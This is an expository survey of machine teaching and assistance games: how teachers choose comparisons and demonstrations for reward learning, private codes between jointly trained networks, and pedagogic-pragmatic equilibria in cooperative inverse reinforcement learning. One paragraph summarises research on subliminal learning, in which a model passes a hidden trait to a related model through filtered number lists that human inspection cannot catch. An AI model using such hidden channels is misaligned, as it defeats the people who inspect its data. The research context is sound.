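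The alternative was to train the student and teacher networks one after the other. The student first learned from random examples of each concept, and was then held fixed while the teacher learned to choose examples for it. Because the student had learned from random examples, the teacher could succeed only by choosing examples that were informative when interpreted in the ordinary way.

In one task, the concept was a rectangle and the teacher could give two points. Students inferred the rectangle under both kinds of training, but the jointly trained teacher's points had no clear relation to it. The teacher trained after its student gave points close to opposite corners, which is also the recommended lesson for boxes in preference-based theory.

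For concepts such as "red" or "red circle", the intuitive lesson was two pictures that share only the required properties. The teacher trained second chose such a pair 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for the jointly trained teacher. In a task with a hierarchy of animal categories, the intuitive lesson was two animals whose smallest common category is the target. The teacher trained second always chose such a pair, while jointly trained teachers did so at most 20% of the time.

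Milli and colleagues also tested the lessons on people. Forty people who saw the trained teacher's pictures classified new ones correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for forty who saw random examples. When the concept was a range of line lengths with two peaks, the success rates were 18% with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. The gains were small, and the experiments didn't include lessons from a jointly trained teacher, so they don't show how much worse people would have learned from a private code.

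The order of training mattered more than the starting point. Training the student on random examples first and then jointly with the teacher produced lessons no easier to interpret than joint training alone. Further rounds of training each network while the other was held fixed didn't improve on the first round either.

Starting with an ordinary learner can make teaching less efficient, as the greenhouse example shows. A robot that has learned from random examples is told "heat in spring" and considers spring–summer and winter–spring equally likely. The owner gains nothing by naming the first season rather than the last, so no convention forms, and the robot can only guess after one example. Two networks trained together could settle on either convention, and the student would then always be right after one example. But that student might fail completely with a teacher from another pair.

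Language models can also unintentionally pass on information that only a closely related model picks up, without any training to communicate. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second model on them, which then began to favour owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The models had no agreement about what the numbers meant, but their shared starting weights acted as a codebook, so a person inspecting the lists would have found nothing about owls to remove.

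## How much does a teacher speed up the learning of a reward function?

A person and a household robot rarely share a private code, so the person can reliably speed up the robot's learning only with examples that the robot takes at face value. When the person is teaching the robot what they value, those examples are mostly demonstrations of a task and comparisons between outcomes.

### Comparisons cut a sphere

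With *d* features, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Doubling every weight doesn't change the result of any comparison, so the robot can learn only the direction of the weight vector. The possible directions form a sphere. With three features, the sphere is an ordinary globe, and each comparison cuts it along a great circle and removes one side.

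Suppose three features matter when laying a table. One comparison narrows the possible weights to half the globe. Two narrow them to a slice shaped like the peel of an orange segment, which always stretches from one point on the globe to the opposite point. A third comparison lets the owner cut off one tip, leaving a triangle around the true weights that is as small as the owner likes.

The same holds for any number of features *d*. If the owner makes fewer than *d* comparisons, some direction is perpendicular to every feature difference in them. Adding any amount of that direction to the true weights changes none of the answers, so the robot cannot rule out weights that point almost 90° away from the true ones. With *d* comparisons, the owner can pick *d* directions closely surrounding the true one and place the comparisons' boundaries so that only the directions between those *d* remain.

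A robot that asks its own questions needs more of them to learn the true direction more precisely. The share of the sphere within a small angle of that direction is roughly proportional to the angle to the power *d* − 1. Each answer yields at most one bit on average, so halving the permitted angle takes about *d* − 1 more questions. With ten features, making the angle a thousand times smaller takes about 90 more questions, while the owner still needs only ten comparisons to teach it.

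Those ten comparisons require a very reliable owner. When a boundary is close to the true weights, the owner likes the two table settings almost equally. In the model of noisy choice that Larian and colleagues use, the chance of picking the better outcome falls to one half as the difference in reward shrinks to zero, so even a slightly unreliable owner would get many of these comparisons wrong.

### How far one comparison moves the robot

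Mirenzi and Admoni measured how much of this advantage a teacher keeps in practice. They measure success by alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between a list of weights and the true one, averaged over every list the robot has not ruled out. Alignment is 0 when the robot has learned nothing and 1 when it is certain of the true weights. They don't just score the robot's average guess, because a single comparison aimed exactly at the truth would make that guess perfect while leaving half of all directions possible.

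If a comparison removes a share *V* of the robot's belief, then

gain in alignment = *V*/(1 − *V*) · (φ − μ)

where φ is the robot's alignment before the comparison and μ is the average alignment of the part removed. Suppose φ is 0.5. Removing half the belief, with an average alignment of 0.3, raises the robot's alignment by 0.2. Removing three quarters of it, with an average alignment of 0.4, raises it by 0.3. The gain therefore depends both on how much the comparison removes and on how wrong the removed part was.

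Mirenzi and Admoni also prove a minimum number of bits for reaching an alignment of 1 − δ, when δ is below one half:

bits ≥ *d*(1 − 2δ)²/(2 ln 2) − 1

For 30 weights and an alignment of 0.8, this comes to just under 7 bits. They describe the bound as loose and use it only to show that the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of weights, whoever picks the comparisons. A questioner gains at most one bit per round on average, so the number of rounds it needs must grow at least as fast as the number of bits. A teacher can gain more than one bit per round, because any boundary through the true weights has at least half of the belief on one side, and the teacher can remove that side.

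### Half as many rounds

In the simulations, the robot had to learn between 10 and 30 weights, with 50 trials for each condition. When the robot asked the questions, it picked the comparison that came closest to splitting its belief in half. A teacher instead picked the true comparison that would remove the most belief, based on the teacher's estimate of what the robot knew.

| Who picks the comparisons | Rounds per weight to reach 0.8 | Rounds for 30 weights |
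|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 48 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot knows | 0.8 | 24 |
| Four teachers unaware of each other's lessons | 1.1 | 33 |
| The same four, when the robot corrects their picture of it | 0.95 | about 29 |

The rounds grew in proportion to the number of weights in every row, so an ideal teacher halved the work at each size.

In the ideal case, a teacher's advantage is much larger than a factor of two, but only when the robot needs high precision. An alignment of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, and even the best teacher needs many comparisons to reach it. The first *k* comparisons give the robot no information about directions at right angles to all *k* feature differences. If there are *d* weights, the comparisons cover on average a share *k*/*d* of a random direction's squared length, which caps alignment at √(*k*/*d*). An alignment of 0.8 therefore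 takes at least 0.64 comparisons per weight. The robot that asked its own questions used 1.6, so no teacher could have reduced the number of comparisons by more than a factor of 2.5.

That cap assumes that a comparison eliminates the weights it contradicts. The simulated robot only assigned them a lower probability, so 2.5 is a guide rather than a strict limit.

The gap between the minimum number of questions a questioner must ask and the minimum number of comparisons a teacher must give widens as the target gets stricter. With many weights, counting bits shows that a questioner needs at least 0.74 questions per weight for an alignment of 0.8, 2.8 for 0.99 and 4.5 for 0.999. A teacher never needs more than one comparison per weight, as long as the right comparisons exist and the answers are reliable. A robot that only has to lay a table roughly right would therefore gain much less from a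 teacher than one that has to balance small risks precisely.

The simulated teacher could also have used fewer comparisons. In each round it removed as much of the robot's belief as it could, without planning ahead or checking how wrong the removed part was. The robot also took every comparison literally. If the two had agreed on an order of preference, two comparisons could in principle have conveyed any number of weights, though only through something close to a private code.

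The simulation made the task easier for both sides by allowing any comparison, even if no two real table settings differ in the way it describes.

### When several people teach one robot

A teacher who picks comparisons has to keep track of what the robot knows, while a robot that asks its own questions does this automatically. Mirenzi and Admoni describe a family that teaches a robot to lay the table over a week. On Monday one person teaches it where the cutlery goes, and on Thursday another shows it where the mug goes. When the first person returns, they teach the mug's position again because they missed Thursday's lesson.

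A teacher's estimate of what the robot believes can lag behind the robot's actual belief, and this lag can be measured in bits. If the teacher doesn't know about a lesson that ruled out three quarters of the robot's possibilities, the estimate falls 2 bits behind. A comparison that the teacher expects to provide 3 bits may then provide only 1, because the robot could already have learned the other 2 from the missed lesson. Repeating old material in this way also helps the teacher catch up a little, since the comparison removes outdated possibilities from the estimate.

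The robot can help by starting each teacher's turn with a statement, in which it shows two arrangements and indicates which one it believes is better. Mirenzi and Admoni tested two ways of choosing the statement. The robot could summarise its average belief, or work out what this teacher had missed and choose the statement that would correct the most. In their worked example with two weights, the teacher's picture was 2 bits behind, and a correction closed the whole gap while a summary closed only 0.68 bits of it.

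In the simulation, corrections recovered about half of the rounds that the four teachers had lost because they didn't know about each other's lessons. Summaries helped with 10 weights, but with 20 or more they were no better than saying nothing. When a robot already has a fairly good idea of the weights, stating its average belief tells a teacher little, because the teacher's outdated picture usually agrees with it.

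To choose a correction, the robot needs a model of what each teacher believes about it. In simulation, this model was exact. With human teachers, the robot has to assume that they draw the same conclusions from a comparison as it does, and that they take in every statement.

Mirenzi and Admoni tested this with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The reward had nine weights, three for each object. Each participant saw a picture of the correct arrangement and built pairs of arrangements, one better than the other. In every block of 16 rounds, the participant took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons were hidden, so half of the teaching came from a program that always had access to what the robot had learned. In the blocks with statements, participants had to restate each one in their own words before continuing.

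Corrections led to higher final alignment than summaries (effect size 0.24) or no statements (effect size 0.30). Each effect size is the average difference between the same person's results under the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.30 means that about 62% of people would do better with corrections than with no statements.

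The researchers also measured how much reward the robot would lose by acting on its current beliefs, and how far participants' own rounds reduced that loss. Corrections again reduced it more than having no statements did, with an effect size of 0.24, but the difference between corrections and summaries was only 0.07 and could easily be chance.

Participants also did two blocks in which the robot asked the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse those blocks. The study therefore shows that a robot can make human teachers slightly better, but not whether they do better than a robot that asks the questions. The factor of two comes entirely from simulated teachers.

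### Teaching by demonstration

A demonstration can rule out far more reward functions than a comparison, since every step gives an inequality for each alternative the person passed up. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. The teacher's main decision is where to start the demonstration.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, worked out good starting points for demonstrations on two small maps. Their algorithm draws many random lists of weights, counts how many fit the demonstrations so far, and adds the demonstration that rules out the most. A demonstration is uninformative when every reasonable reward leads to the same route, so the algorithm tends to start where two routes are almost equally good and the teacher's choice shows how they weigh distance against terrain.

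In each of two tasks where the robot had to learn how heavily to penalize each kind of terrain, one demonstration chosen by the teacher was enough. With random starting points, the robot needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on average to reach similar performance. In two tasks with rival destinations, it needed about 8 times as many. These ratios are much larger than Mirenzi and Admoni's factor of two, but they measure the teacher's advantage over random examples, not over a robot that asks well-chosen questions.

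Most people did not find the best demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes had 80 people each teach one task by clicking on a starting point, from which the computer drew the correct route. Of the 40 who received no advice, 5 taught optimally. The other 40 first read a short explanation that a path is more informative when the alternatives nearby are also good, and 17 of them taught optimally.

The average lesson was still far from the best one. In a task where dark terrain used ten times as much battery, unadvised teachers failed to rule out 54% of the possible weights and advised teachers 30%, compared with 0.06% for the best demonstration. The advice made a statistically significant difference in only one task, which is the second according to the paper's table but the third according to its text. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) adapts the same idea, using guidance based on machine teaching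 to steer novices towards near-optimal demonstrations of an example task, with the aim of helping them teach other skills better too.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the 2012 algorithm often stops too early. Suppose two steps from the same place are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both. Each must then be at least as good as the other, so the weights must lie exactly on a flat boundary. The boundary has no volume, so no randomly drawn weights fall on it. The algorithm then stops as if nothing were left to teach, even though the demonstrations may not have ruled out any direction within the boundary.

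Brown and Niekum list all the inequalities that the teacher's complete behaviour implies, then look for the fewest demonstrations that together imply the same ones, so they don't have to measure volumes. This is the set cover problem again, and a greedy method gives a good approximation. In their example, a six-cell grid, a demonstration that starts in the top right corner, where the robot has to go around a grey cell, implies all of the inequalities. Another correct demonstration doesn't rule out that grey and white cells are equally bad.

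The same difficulty arises for a robot that copies actions without inferring a reward. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that finding the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches such a robot is also a set cover problem. It also shows that a greedy teacher's set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

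These teachers prepare the whole lesson in advance. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) let the teacher watch the learner and choose each demonstration in response. They prove that a teacher who knows exactly how the learner updates needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner's performance within ε of the teacher's. This holds if the learner's reward model can represent the task well enough and there is always a demonstration that pushes the learner's weights almost straight towards the target.

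The number of demonstrations grows with the precision required, unlike the ideal teacher's *d* comparisons, because this learner adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration instead of eliminating candidate weights. Even a perfect teacher can therefore remove only part of the remaining error at a time.

Kamalaruban and colleagues also tested a teacher who knows much less. After every five demonstrations, this teacher has the learner drive in a simulator, then picks demonstrations where the learner's performance differs most from the teacher's. The learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations and almost as fast as with the all-knowing teacher.

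The strategy failed when the learner could not represent the teacher's preferences. The teacher liked to drive in the carpool lane unless police were present, but the learner could only add up separate scores for the lane and the police. The teacher kept demonstrating that one situation without progress, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. Once the learner had a more flexible reward model, it again learned faster from the teacher than from random demonstrations.

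Larian and colleagues (2026) extend Brown and Niekum's method to several kinds of feedback. With a budget of five examples in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most and emergency stops the least. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed them down the most, because a comparison can also show which of two bad routes is better, while a demonstration only shows that one route is best. So a teacher with little time should usually demonstrate, but one with plenty of time can gain more from comparisons.

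### When the learner considers what the teacher left out

Most of these teachers work with learners that ignore the fact that a teacher chose the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum also propose a learner that uses this fact, and they report that it learns more efficiently from informative demonstrations than a standard method does. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, measured how much a learner gains from knowing that a teacher chose the examples. In each round, the teacher picks the most helpful of up to 20 possible examples. The learner first adjusts its weights to fit that example, then adjusts them again so that a helpful teacher would have been more likely to pick it over the others.

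In one task, the learner had to find 64 reward weights, one for each square of a grid. A helpful teacher gave an ordinary learner a noticeable but limited advantage over random examples. A learner that took the teacher's choice of examples into account improved far more, and the same pattern held in regression and image classification. This learner still beat the ordinary one when it could compare the chosen example with only one that the teacher had not chosen.

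Yuan and colleagues repeated the grid task with human teachers on smaller maps. Each person taught both kinds of learner by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows, and the learner that took these choices into account did better on every map. It did worse with people than with a simulated teacher, because people did not choose exactly as it assumed. It lost its advantage when the teacher picked arrows at random, because it treated the random choices as informative.

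### What choosing examples cannot fix

Some reward functions predict exactly the same examples, so a teacher can't distinguish them by choosing among those examples. In teaching theory, two hypotheses that give every instance the same label have no teaching sets. Collusion-free schemes can't distinguish them either, because any lesson for either one is consistent with the other, so the two always clash.

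Scale is the simplest case, because doubling every weight leaves the best choice unchanged. Noisy choices don't reveal the scale either. In Larian and colleagues' model, the probability of a choice depends on the reward multiplied by the person's reliability, so doubling the weights and halving the reliability would leave those probabilities unchanged.

Another ambiguity comes from reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Shaping adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns a number to every situation and γ is the factor by which the robot discounts each later step. In the discounted sum of these additions along a route, the Φ terms for intermediate situations cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting situation) if Φ is zero wherever a route can end. The total reward of every route from the same start therefore changes by the same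 amount, so the best route stays the same.

For example, a robot might believe that it gains five points for entering the hallway and loses five for leaving it. If the robot doesn't discount later steps, these points cancel out on every trip from the kitchen to the desk, so those trips give no evidence against the belief. Comparing trips that start in different places could reveal the mistake, because a trip that starts in the hallway loses five points without first gaining them. If trips can also end in the hallway, the robot might stop there to keep its points.

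Brown and Niekum accept such ambiguities and aim to teach good behaviour instead of the exact reward. They prove that any reward under which the teacher's behaviour is optimal leads to equally good results in the same environment, unless that reward is the same everywhere. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the robot moves to a different environment.

Larian and colleagues show why lessons in one environment may not be enough, even with unlimited feedback. If all the fragile objects in a house are in the living room, the robot can't tell whether its owner wants it to be careful with fragile objects or careful in the living room. Some direction in the space of reward weights is at right angles to every feature difference possible in that house. The robot can add any amount of that direction to its weights without contradicting any example, but the resulting weights may be wrong for a house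 with a vase in the kitchen.

A teacher who can choose the house can remove this ambiguity, which more examples from the first house can't do. Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks environments that together reveal as many differences as possible, then picks examples within them. They tested it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 with lava, keeping 10 of each for the final test. Robots taught by the algorithm lost no reward in the new grid worlds and almost none in those with lava, while robots taught with the same number of random examples did worse. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, and the new environments resembled those used for teaching.

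Changing the environment does not resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described in 2018. To infer what a person wants from what they do, a learner needs a model of how the person's choices follow from their values. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person who wants to act exactly as they do, a person who wants nothing and acts from habit, and a person who always does the opposite of what would serve them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these absurd explanations can be about as simple as the true one.

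A less extreme version could affect the robot carrying coffee past a laptop. Its owner accepts a nine-second detour and refuses an eleven-second one. Keeping the laptop safe may be worth ten seconds to the owner, or it may be worth twenty, but impatience makes each second feel twice as long as it should. Both kinds of owner would accept and refuse the same detours, so the robot can't tell them apart from those choices, however carefully the owner picks the examples. A learner that considers why its teacher chose an example can distinguish some goals that it couldn't from behaviour alone, but it also has to assume something about how people choose.

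## Why does a human in an assistance game teach instead of merely acting well?

Teaching theory assumes that the teacher wants to teach. But the owner of a household robot usually has a job to get done, and a demonstration chosen to be informative can slow the job down. An assistance game models both the job and the teaching, so it can show when a person gains by teaching and how much teaching they should do.

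### Two players and one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a human and a robot who act in the same world. It consists of:

- the states the world can be in, and the actions open to each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) for each state *s*, human action *a*ᴴ and robot action *a*ᴿ, where θ stands for what the human wants
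- the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ
- the discount factor γ for later rewards

Both players know all of this, but only the human sees the actual value of θ. At each step, each player chooses an action, sees what the other did, and receives the same reward. The robot's strategy may depend on the states and actions so far, but not on θ.

For the robot carrying coffee past a laptop, θ could be the longest detour its owner would accept. The robot gets the same score as its owner, so it has a reason to learn θ. It doesn't adopt the owner's wishes as its own. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should bring the coffee without wanting any itself.

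A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total discounted reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. It is the best the two could do if they agreed on their strategies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a real human and robot usually can't agree in advance like this.

They also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. For the human, that belief is part of the situation, like the position of the cup, so an action can be worth taking because of how it changes the belief. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the robot's environment, so the human had no reason to act differently for the robot's sake.

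### Two staples or one of each

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person is an expert who does whatever earns the most reward, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a person would do that if a robot were learning from them this way. In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

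An expert who prefers staples even slightly makes two staples. An expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly one half. A robot that expects an expert and sees one of each therefore infers that θ is one half, and makes 50 of each. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ is below one half, with an average of one quarter, and makes 90 staples.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they earn 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples earn 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, they earn only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which earn 50, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 on its own items to gain 4.10 on the robot's.

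Making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so one of each is better for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. The average θ in that range is still one half, so the robot has no reason to change its response. The human's and the robot's strategies are now best responses to each other, and the human is no longer acting as an expert.

The theorem based on this example states only that such games exist. In this game, teaching raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3, because expert behaviour is already best for most values of θ, those far enough from one half. The gain is concentrated among people who value both items almost equally, and for them it can reach about a tenth of the total.

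### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a larger task. The human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random position and steered itself. The reward at each place was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a point on the map.

The simulated teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

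Here φ(τ) gives the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ gives the totals the robot would expect from a person with weights θ. The first term is the reward the path earns. The second penalises a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward.

In one example, the map had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else. The teacher visited both, and the robot's estimate of the reward was much closer to the true reward.

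The researchers drew 500 sets of weights for each number of features and gave the robot both kinds of demonstration for each set. Teaching beat expert behaviour on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, the error in the estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour that the estimated and true rewards predict. Teaching's advantage was highly significant (*F* above 962 and *p* below 0.0001 on every measure). These statistics show that teaching helped consistently, but they don't measure how much reward it saved. On the second and third measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

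The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderately reliable human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the path the human takes. If the robot expects perfect behaviour, the teacher has no way to show it which of the many rewards with the same best path is the right one.

Acting well can also be a poor strategy when the human doesn't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who learns the value of several options by trying them, while a robot sees which options the human tries but not how well they turn out. A human who does better alone doesn't always do better with the robot's help, because making choices that reveal what they have found may matter more. For example, a person who repeats an option whenever it works and switches whenever it doesn't would reveal each result to the robot,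 even if that is a poor way to search alone.

### Teaching only as much as it pays

Theories of optimal teaching make efficient learning the goal. In an assistance game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress, nobody tells the human to teach or rewards the robot for learning. Teaching and learning arise from the reward the two share, to the extent that a better-informed robot earns more of it.

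A lesson in an assistance game can therefore convey far less than a teaching set. In the office-supply game, the robot never finds out whether θ is 0.1 or 0.2, because it should make 90 staples in either case. The human needs only three different messages for infinitely many values of θ.

The human may also withhold useful information when conveying it would lose more reward than it gains. The robot should make 50 of each whenever θ is between 4/9 and 5/9 (about 0.444 to 0.556), which is slightly wider than the range in which the human makes one of each. If θ is 0.445, the robot would earn an extra 0.05 by making 50 of each, but the human would first have to give up 0.11 by making one of each.

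Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people adapt their behaviour in this way. In one experiment, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, people who were showing the goal arrived from the side that best distinguished it from the others on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were just trying to reach it.

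Their other experiment was closer to an assistance game, because teachers earned points for their own route as well as for their partner's later performance. The route crossed tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while teachers went out of their way to visit different safe colours and often stepped back and forth between them. On average, teachers returned to a previously visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

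The two groups earned about the same on their own routes. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the experiment shows that people teach when it doesn't lower their reward, but not how much reward they would give up to teach. A standard algorithm that assumed people were only doing the task still learned the rewards better from those who were teaching.

### A human and a robot whose strategies define each other

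The robots in these examples interpret each action literally, as if the human were acting alone. But if humans have a reason to teach, a robot should expect them to, and humans can then take that expectation into account. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a pair of strategies that are already consistent with each other. The pedagogic human considers how the robot will interpret each action, and the pragmatic robot interprets each action as the choice of such a human.

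In their model, the robot moves first in each turn and the human responds. Let *Q*(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) be the total reward the two can expect if they choose these actions in state *s*, when the robot's current belief is *b*. The human chooses better actions more often, but not always:

*P*(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*s*, *b*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ))

The number β measures how rational the human is. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the human almost always picks the best action. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

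*b*′(θ) ∝ *P*(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, *a*ᴿ; θ) · *b*(θ)

These formulas depend on each other. The human can't work out *Q* without knowing what the robot will believe after each action, because that belief affects what the robot does next. To update its belief, the robot needs to know how likely the human was to choose the action it observed. An equilibrium satisfies both formulas at once. Fisac and colleagues find one by starting at the end of the game, where no later turn depends on the robot's belief, and working backwards.

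In one example, a robot helps a person cook. The robot believes the person wants salad, but they want soup. Both recipes use tomatoes and toast, but only the salad uses spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot concludes that they want soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it doesn't infer that they want soup. The person does the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets it.

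With four recipes and no initial preference among them, the chance of making the right meal was:

| How rational the human is | Expert human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Fully rational | 71% | 100% |

When the human is very unreliable, neither pair does well, because an action chosen almost at random carries little information.

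In the table, the human and the robot change together. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also varied the human separately in a similar cooking game. Averaged over robots trained with different models of the human, a pedagogic human got the right meal more than 90% of the time, even when they sometimes made mistakes. A human who ignored the robot's need to learn got the right meal about 70% of the time if fully rational, and about 40% if not. Malik and colleagues also report encouraging signs of pedagogic behaviour in a pilot study with real people, which they describe as very preliminary.

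In the cooking game, a person can also signal by waiting. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but two cooks can prepare four portions in two turns and a sandwich needs only three, so one of them can skip a turn.

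Agents can learn such signals without anyone working out the equilibrium. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) trains an agent that knows which objects are good together with a helper that doesn't. If the first object to appear is bad, the agent stays still, and the helper concludes that the other kind is good and collects it. With the helper, the agent takes about 4 actions per episode instead of 29, and the average reward rises from 5.99 to 9.29 out of an expected maximum of 10.

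An assistance game may have several equilibria. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that each button stands for its own colour, but the reverse works just as well if both sides expect it. The shared reward gives them no reason to prefer either convention, as with the private codes of jointly trained networks. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on whichever stands out.

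### How one block can reveal the goal

Equilibria are hard to compute because the human's strategy must assign an action to every possible goal. With four actions and four recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 such strategies for a single turn, and each extra recipe multiplies the number by four. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through them by using the fact that once the robot's response to each human action is fixed, the best action for each goal follows directly. For a game with three recipes, this cut the time from more than six minutes to about a tenth of a second. Larger games are still too hard to solve exactly while a robot is working.

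Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which four levels of reasoning are enough:

1. A literal human works towards the goal as if alone.
2. A literal robot assumes it is watching that human.
3. A pedagogic human chooses actions by how the literal robot will respond.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes it is watching the pedagogic human.

Their example is a building task. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one more, and then the robot adds another. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

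Suppose the human puts a block at the side. A literal human who wanted the wide shape would always do this. One who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since both placements are equally good. If the literal robot's belief in the wide shape was *b* beforehand, it is now at most

*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.25, this is 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the human had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side. Either way they build the tall shape, so the human can't get the wide one. The same happens whenever *b* is below one third. A more rational human can't prevent it, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.

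The pedagogic human anticipates these responses and also allows for mistakes by the literal robot. With *b* at 0.25 and the robot's own rationality set to 1, the expected points are:

| The human wants | If the human puts a block at the side | If the human puts a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

After a block on top, the literal robot knows the human wants the tall shape and finishes it 88% of the time by putting its block at the side. After a block at the side, it is less certain and finishes the tall shape only 60% of the time. A human who wants the tall shape would therefore rather start on top, so only a human who wants the wide shape has a reason to start at the side.

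The pragmatic robot works this out, so after a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape approaches 1 as the human becomes more rational. It then adds a second block there to complete the wide shape. With a less rational human, its belief rises less, from the same starting value of 0.25 to only about 0.40 if the human's β is 1 and about 0.86 if β is 5.

This result depends on the literal robot making mistakes. If it always chose the action it thought best, it would build the tall shape whatever the human did, and the human would gain nothing by choosing one placement over the other. As its mistakes become rarer, the human gains less by signaling. If the literal robot's rationality is 10 instead of 1, someone who wants the tall shape gains only 0.04 points by starting on top, down from 0.56. Lazarski and Fisac assume a perfectly rational human, who acts on any advantage, however small,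 but a real person might not notice a gain of 0.04 points.

### When four levels are enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning leads to an optimal equilibrium if the game meets two conditions:

- Each goal has its own signal. No action that is best for the pedagogic human under one goal is also best under another.
- Signals cost nothing. After the human gives one, the robot can still respond so that they earn as much as if it had known the goal from the start.

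If both conditions hold, the robot knows the goal after one action, and the two earn as much as any pair could. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, so further levels of reasoning wouldn't help. A robot can check the conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The block game meets both conditions. A person who wants the tall shape can start on top without losing any points, because the robot can add the side block afterwards. The office-supply game meets neither, because it has more goals than actions, and because a person with θ at 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to signal.

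The four levels also help in choosing a convention. They start from the literal human, who would not put a block on top if they wanted the wide shape, so a block there naturally suggests the tall one. The button example has no such starting point if pressing a button does nothing by itself. The method also would not find the one-example lessons for the greenhouse, because each heated season fits two schedules equally well.

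Lazarski and Fisac call their pragmatic robot corrigible, meaning that the human can redirect it from any starting belief with a single action. This corrigibility covers only the goals on the robot's list and relies on the human choosing actions as the robot expects. The robot may be wrong about whether the human is literal or pedagogic. Milli and Dragan (2019) examine this problem in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*.

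### Which limits this gets around

The limit of one bit per yes-or-no answer doesn't apply here, because the human chooses an action after seeing the goal. If there were 16 equally likely goals and the human signaled each with a different action, one action would give the robot 4 bits. A robot that could only ask yes-or-no questions would need at least four answers to learn as much.

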